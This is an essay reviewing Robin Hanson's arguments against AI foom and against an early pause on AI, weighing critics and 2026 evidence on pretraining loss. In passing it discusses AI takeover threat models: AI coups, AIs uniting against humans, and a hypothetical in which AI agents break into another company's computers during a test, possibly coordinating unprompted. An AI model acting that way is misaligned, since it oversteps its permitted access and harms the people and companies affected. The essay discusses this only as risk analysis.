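The most striking new evidence concerns pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, before developers train it further for particular uses. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) wrote *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, using figures that OpenAI had released for 13 of its models. Loss on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast.

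This looks like the kind of jump that Hanson considers rare. But in *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining, then solved the problem and applied the research it had accumulated all at once. If so, the jump consisted of many modest improvements, as Hanson would expect. It would also show that small improvements can build up inside one company and come out together. The public got the loss figures only in November, nine months after the trend changed, which is a concern for anyone who relies on noticing an acceleration early.

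Lower loss doesn't always mean greater ability, however. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly equal loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for succeeding at tasks. Two broad indexes of capability don't show the 2026 break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers hypothesize that this may be because models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

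Progress in AI capabilities had already sped up once, when developers introduced models that reason at length before they answer. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports no speedup on one of its four measures, a set of machine-learning tasks that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers hadn't focused their reinforcement learning on such tasks. This fits Hanson's view that much improvement is task-specific.

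Rivals seem to be improving too. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) released Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time. That is some evidence against one system getting far ahead of all the others, but the two curves don't show how quickly one company could match a sudden advance by the other.

Foom also has to start with AI that can improve AI. Lorica reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them. If that happens, it will be much harder to doubt that AI can improve AI, though Hanson could still question the size of the gain.

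Hanson still relied on the breadth of past economic transitions in his Info-Tech interview, about two years after he debated Shapira. Shapira's case depends less on foom than Yudkowsky's did in 2008. In *Will AI Actually Destroy Humanity*, a series of debates recorded in June 2026, Shapira argued that superintelligence is coming soon, that people won't align the first systems, and that the outcome would be lethal even if they did. The last claim doesn't require one system to get ahead of the others, so Hanson would need more than his doubts about foom to answer it.

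## Why does Hanson oppose pausing or regulating AI early?

Hanson opposes slowing AI down only partly because he doubts foom. In April 2023 the hosts of Bankless asked whether he would support a pause if governments could enforce it worldwide, and he said no. His other reasons concern when safety work is useful, what already restrains powerful agents, who would enforce a pause, and what people should expect of their descendants.

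### When to start

Hanson told AI Impacts in 2019 that AI would be a big part of the world when it arrived and would deserve a fair amount of effort at some point. But he favors waiting, because people can then find out how the systems work and how firms use them, and will still have the resources they would otherwise have spent on guesses.

Hanson asked his interviewers to imagine people in the year 1000 trying to solve nuclear war, social media addiction or police invasions of privacy. Some researchers accept that AI's worst problems may be distant but want to train specialists in advance. Hanson replied that this makes sense only if building the field would take about as long as the problem will take to arrive. He also worried that years of public warnings would teach people to ignore them, even once the danger was real.

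The main objection to waiting is that a first failure may leave no second chance. Hanson accepts that starting now would be justified if the danger could arrive suddenly at an unknown date, and called this "a perfectly plausible argument given that scenario". His advice to wait therefore depends on his estimate that Yudkowsky's scenario has less than a 1% chance of happening, and even that may be too high to justify waiting. A 0.5% chance that all eight billion people die means 40 million expected deaths. That is a good reason to fund research early, but a weaker reason for a pause, which would cost far more.

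In 2019 Hanson thought human-level AI was at least a century away, but developers now have capable systems that researchers can test and repair, so much of the work is no longer early. In *This Time Is Always Different* (2026), he argues that a pause would teach people little because they learn about AI mostly from experience with it. But the 2023 open letter asked labs only to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Researchers could have kept using and studying the existing systems, which they still understood poorly, and learned a good deal from them.

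### Why nobody robs the retired

Hanson has long thought that people should rely on law more than on shared values. Hanania lists his October 2009 essay "Prefer Law to Values". On Bankless, Hanson gave the example of retired people. Workers are physically able to kill them and take their savings, but this would damage the institutions that keep the peace among everyone else, and each worker would have to wonder who was next. Hanson expects humans to retire in a similar way, living on their savings while AIs run the economy and use the same courts and property rights to settle their own disputes.

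He also doubts that AIs would unite against humans. People form coalitions by age, job, region and much else, and a new coalition can always break up an old one. He could imagine humans and AIs who are good with words allied against humans and AIs who are good with shapes. His hosts thought that humans competing with robots for resources would easily set aside their quarrels with each other. Hanson agreed that a war between humans and robots was possible, and said it was far more likely than a single AI destroying everyone.

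The comparison with retirees leaves out several things that protect them. Retirees vote, many workers have retired parents, and nearly all workers expect to retire themselves. AIs would have no such reasons to respect human savings. Institutions can also keep the peace within one group while excluding another. European settlers in North America, for example, enforced property law among themselves while taking land from the people already living there. Hanson's argument works only if AIs would find it hard to exclude humans without endangering their own rights. That is plausible while humans and AIs trade constantly, but less so once humans have little to sell.

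Hanson returned to the subject in *Why not wait on AI risk?* (2022). A commenter on *Linkpost*, a forum post about the essay, complained that Hanson gives his own argument for safety without engaging with the arguments for risk. As the commenter describes it, Hanson reasons that coups already happen among humans, so AI coups deserve no extra concern unless there is some special reason for it. A large gap in ability between AIs and everyone who might stop them would be such a reason.

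Hanson does support some measures. In *This Time Is Always Different*, he suggests insurance against job losses and says he is willing to use legal liability to "modestly deter the worse scenarios". People have to buy insurance before they need it, so he supports some early preparation. Liability is less useful against the worst outcomes, since a company can't compensate anyone for human extinction.

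### What a small failure would prove

According to a summary by AI Impacts, Hanson expects concrete signs of trouble to appear before it is too late. It is less clear how much people could conclude from such a sign if, for example, several AI agents were to break into another company's computers during a test but do little damage.

Someone who agrees with Hanson could say that waiting had helped, because researchers would have a real failure to study instead of an imagined one, and a court could make the developer pay for the harm.

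A critic could answer that a warning helps only if people notice it in time and the next failure is also small enough to survive. If the agents had worked together unprompted, the case would also weaken Hanson's complaint on Bankless that people who fear AI just assume AIs can coordinate easily. And the court would be restraining a company, whereas Hanson's argument depends on law restraining AIs that companies no longer control.

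Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that the world is "considerably closer to real danger" than it was in 2023. But he criticises people who called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them, and he wants a pragmatic approach to the risks. A commenter on *This Time Is Always Different* thinks a general pause will never happen. The commenter mentions the US government's pause on the rollout of a model called Fable, and says the practical question is how to release superhuman models without undue short-term risk.

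### What a pause would require

Hanson thinks a short pause would probably become a long one. He told Bankless that researchers would learn little during the six-month pause proposed in 2023, so its main purpose must be to give governments time to extend it by law. The public might well approve. In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis* (2023), Hanson cites a survey of 20,810 American adults in which 69% appeared to support a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development.

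His main comparison is with nuclear power. Around 1970, he says, regulators began letting safety requirements rise until they used up any savings, so nuclear power could never become cheaper than the alternatives. People remained afraid however safe the plants became. He expects the same with AI, because people fear that AIs will be different from them and outcompete them, and no safety test can rule that out. In *This Time Is Always Different* he adds that he knows of no committee that blocked a big change until it looked good and then allowed it, and that committees have typically kept blocking.

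A pause would also be hard to enforce. Much of the software is public, and a ban on billion-dollar projects would leave many smaller ones running. If only some countries took part, the United States would mainly lose its lead. An effective pause would therefore have to be global, and Hanson calls the powers it would need "scary huge".

He thinks the world is already moving in this direction without a world government. Elites in each field talk mainly to one another, agree on what is right and apply it almost everywhere, as he says they did with nuclear energy, medical ethics and Covid. People like this because it seems to solve shared problems. But Hanson told Bankless that such a world would eventually have to stop anyone from settling near another star, since the settlers would be beyond its control and their descendants might come back as rivals. Humanity could then stay at home for thousands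 of years, regulating itself. In *To Imagine AI, Imagine No AI*, from May 2023, Hanson writes, "To appreciate an AI future, consider a future without AI," and asks readers to imagine that people have prevented "forever" any AI that might take control.

A limited pause wouldn't do that. In *Pause For Thought* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander describes a version that lasts only until governments have set up a regulator, with measures such as limits on chip exports to countries that refuse to cooperate. He accepts that regulators tend to prevent good things along with bad ones. After the United States created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1975, companies finished dozens of reactors they had already planned but built almost none of those they proposed later. Alexander says the country has had no major nuclear accident since then, which is true only if the partial meltdown at Three Mile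 Island in 1979 doesn't count as major.

Nuclear power is also a poor example of a permanent worldwide block. France built most of its reactors after 1970, and China is still building them. Hanson says that regions that blocked big changes have done badly on average, but part of the damage came from falling behind regions that didn't. In a global pause, no region would fall behind in this way, though everyone would wait longer for the benefits.

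Hanson once drew a distinction that helps the case for a pause. The Long Reflection is a proposal that humanity put off irreversible choices while it works out what it values. *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* quotes his objection that preventing all such change for centuries would take far more intrusive coordination than preventing "a few exceptional and localized existential risks", such as nuclear war. Supporters of a pause think advanced AI is one of those exceptional risks.

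### The debate with Jaan Tallinn

Tallinn, who organised the 2023 letter, argued for a pause in a debate with Hanson that May. According to Reason's *Jaan Tallinn and Robin Hanson*, Hanson thinks much of the anxiety about AI is a general "future fear" that could hold back useful technology. Reason's announcement of the debate, *Hit pause on AI research before it's too late*, quotes him as saying that most people would probably have voted against most past changes if they had understood what was coming.

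Tallinn told The Cognitive Revolution in *Pausing the AI Revolution?* that people at the labs talk reasonably about being careful and coordinating, but "there's always one missing component: when." Chace reports in *Jann Tallinn on the London Futurists Podcast* that Tallinn asked people to look at the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and judge the probabilities for themselves. Tallinn thinks uncertainty about when dangerous systems will arrive is a reason to delay.

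Hanson's point about fear may explain why a pause is popular, but it doesn't answer Tallinn's question. Anyone who advises waiting for clearer signs has to say which signs would be enough. Hanson has offered one, a faster loss of jobs to AI, but job losses might not reveal a system that a developer used mainly for its own research.

### Heirs or invaders

Hanson thinks many worries about AI are really worries about the future. *Robin Hanson asks "Why Not Wait On AI Risk?"* quotes his conclusion that the issue is "much more about change in general than about AI in particular". He compares these worries to fears about immigrants or about young people who question traditions. On Bankless, he said people today have rejected much of what their ancestors held most dear, including their religions and clan loyalties. He expects later generations to reject much of what we value, with or without AI.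 In *AI is Acceleration* (2026), he writes that AI may simply bring these changes sooner, and that preventing them would require ancestors to have unprecedented power over their descendants.

Hanson means "descendants" literally. Firms build AIs to do jobs that humans do, and language models learn from human writing. In *This Time Is Always Different* he says AIs are therefore inheriting human values, including some respect for ancestors. He admits they might kill their ancestors but calls this "hardly something to expect".

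David Hoffman, one of the Bankless hosts, objected that an AI lacks the biological history a child gets from its parents. Hanson replied that human-made AIs would still be much more like us than anything aliens might build, though he didn't promise they would be very similar. He said the future he describes differs from Yudkowsky's mainly in its speed, how many AIs share power, how far their values move from ours, and whether they respect property. He is willing to see AIs displace humans by competing lawfully, but he doesn't excuse theft or murder.

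Human children share much more with their parents than a body of writing, including similar senses and emotions and years of depending on other people. A daughter who gives up her parents' religion still knows what pain and friendship are. In the past, values also changed mostly as one generation replaced another, whereas AIs could displace people who are still alive.

The possibility that AIs aren't conscious is a bigger problem for Hanson than their having different values. He told Info-Tech that he doesn't much mind whether the future shares his culture, as long as it is full of beings who find their lives about as meaningful as most humans have. But he says in *AI is Acceleration* that we have almost no data on which physical systems are conscious. If AIs aren't conscious, they can't find their lives meaningful, and a future full of them wouldn't meet his condition.

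People can accept AIs as heirs and still favor delay. A commenter on *This Time Is Always Different* agreed that AIs will be our descendants, but pointed out that parents don't let children drive until they are mature enough to do it safely.

### Cultural drift

Hanson now worries more about human culture than about AI. According to Info-Tech's summary of his view, the greatest risk is that humanity loses its ability to evolve culturally. In *AI is Acceleration* he explains how this could happen. Until a few centuries ago there were many cultures under strong selection, and both they and their surroundings changed slowly, so most norms suited the conditions people lived in. Capitalism then put firms under intense competition and made work more regimented. People used their new wealth to keep love, friendship, parenting and government free of that pressure. Those parts of life now change quickly,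 with less variety and weaker selection to remove harmful norms.

He takes this personally, and *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes an essay in which he says he feels "betrayed and adrift" and can't stay loyal to his culture. The worry also fits his opposition to global regulation, since worldwide agreement leaves fewer different norms for selection to choose among. He thinks AI might even help. He expects large firms to eventually constrain life outside work as well, which would make the norms there adaptive again, and AIs competing for subsistence wages could bring that about sooner.

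A commenter on *AI is Acceleration* objected that Hanson never makes clear what "adaptive" means. If an adaptive culture is one that lasts, then the older cultures he calls adaptive were not, because modern culture replaced them.

Hanson accepts that too many big cultural changes are harming the world, but he sees little hope of slowing change overall and little reason to block a few changes at random. Supporters of a pause, however, single out AI because they think a mistake with it could be quick and final. Low birth rates shrink a population over generations, which leaves time to try remedies. By Hanson's own reasoning about when to start addressing a danger, the faster one deserves early attention more, even if the slower one is more likely.
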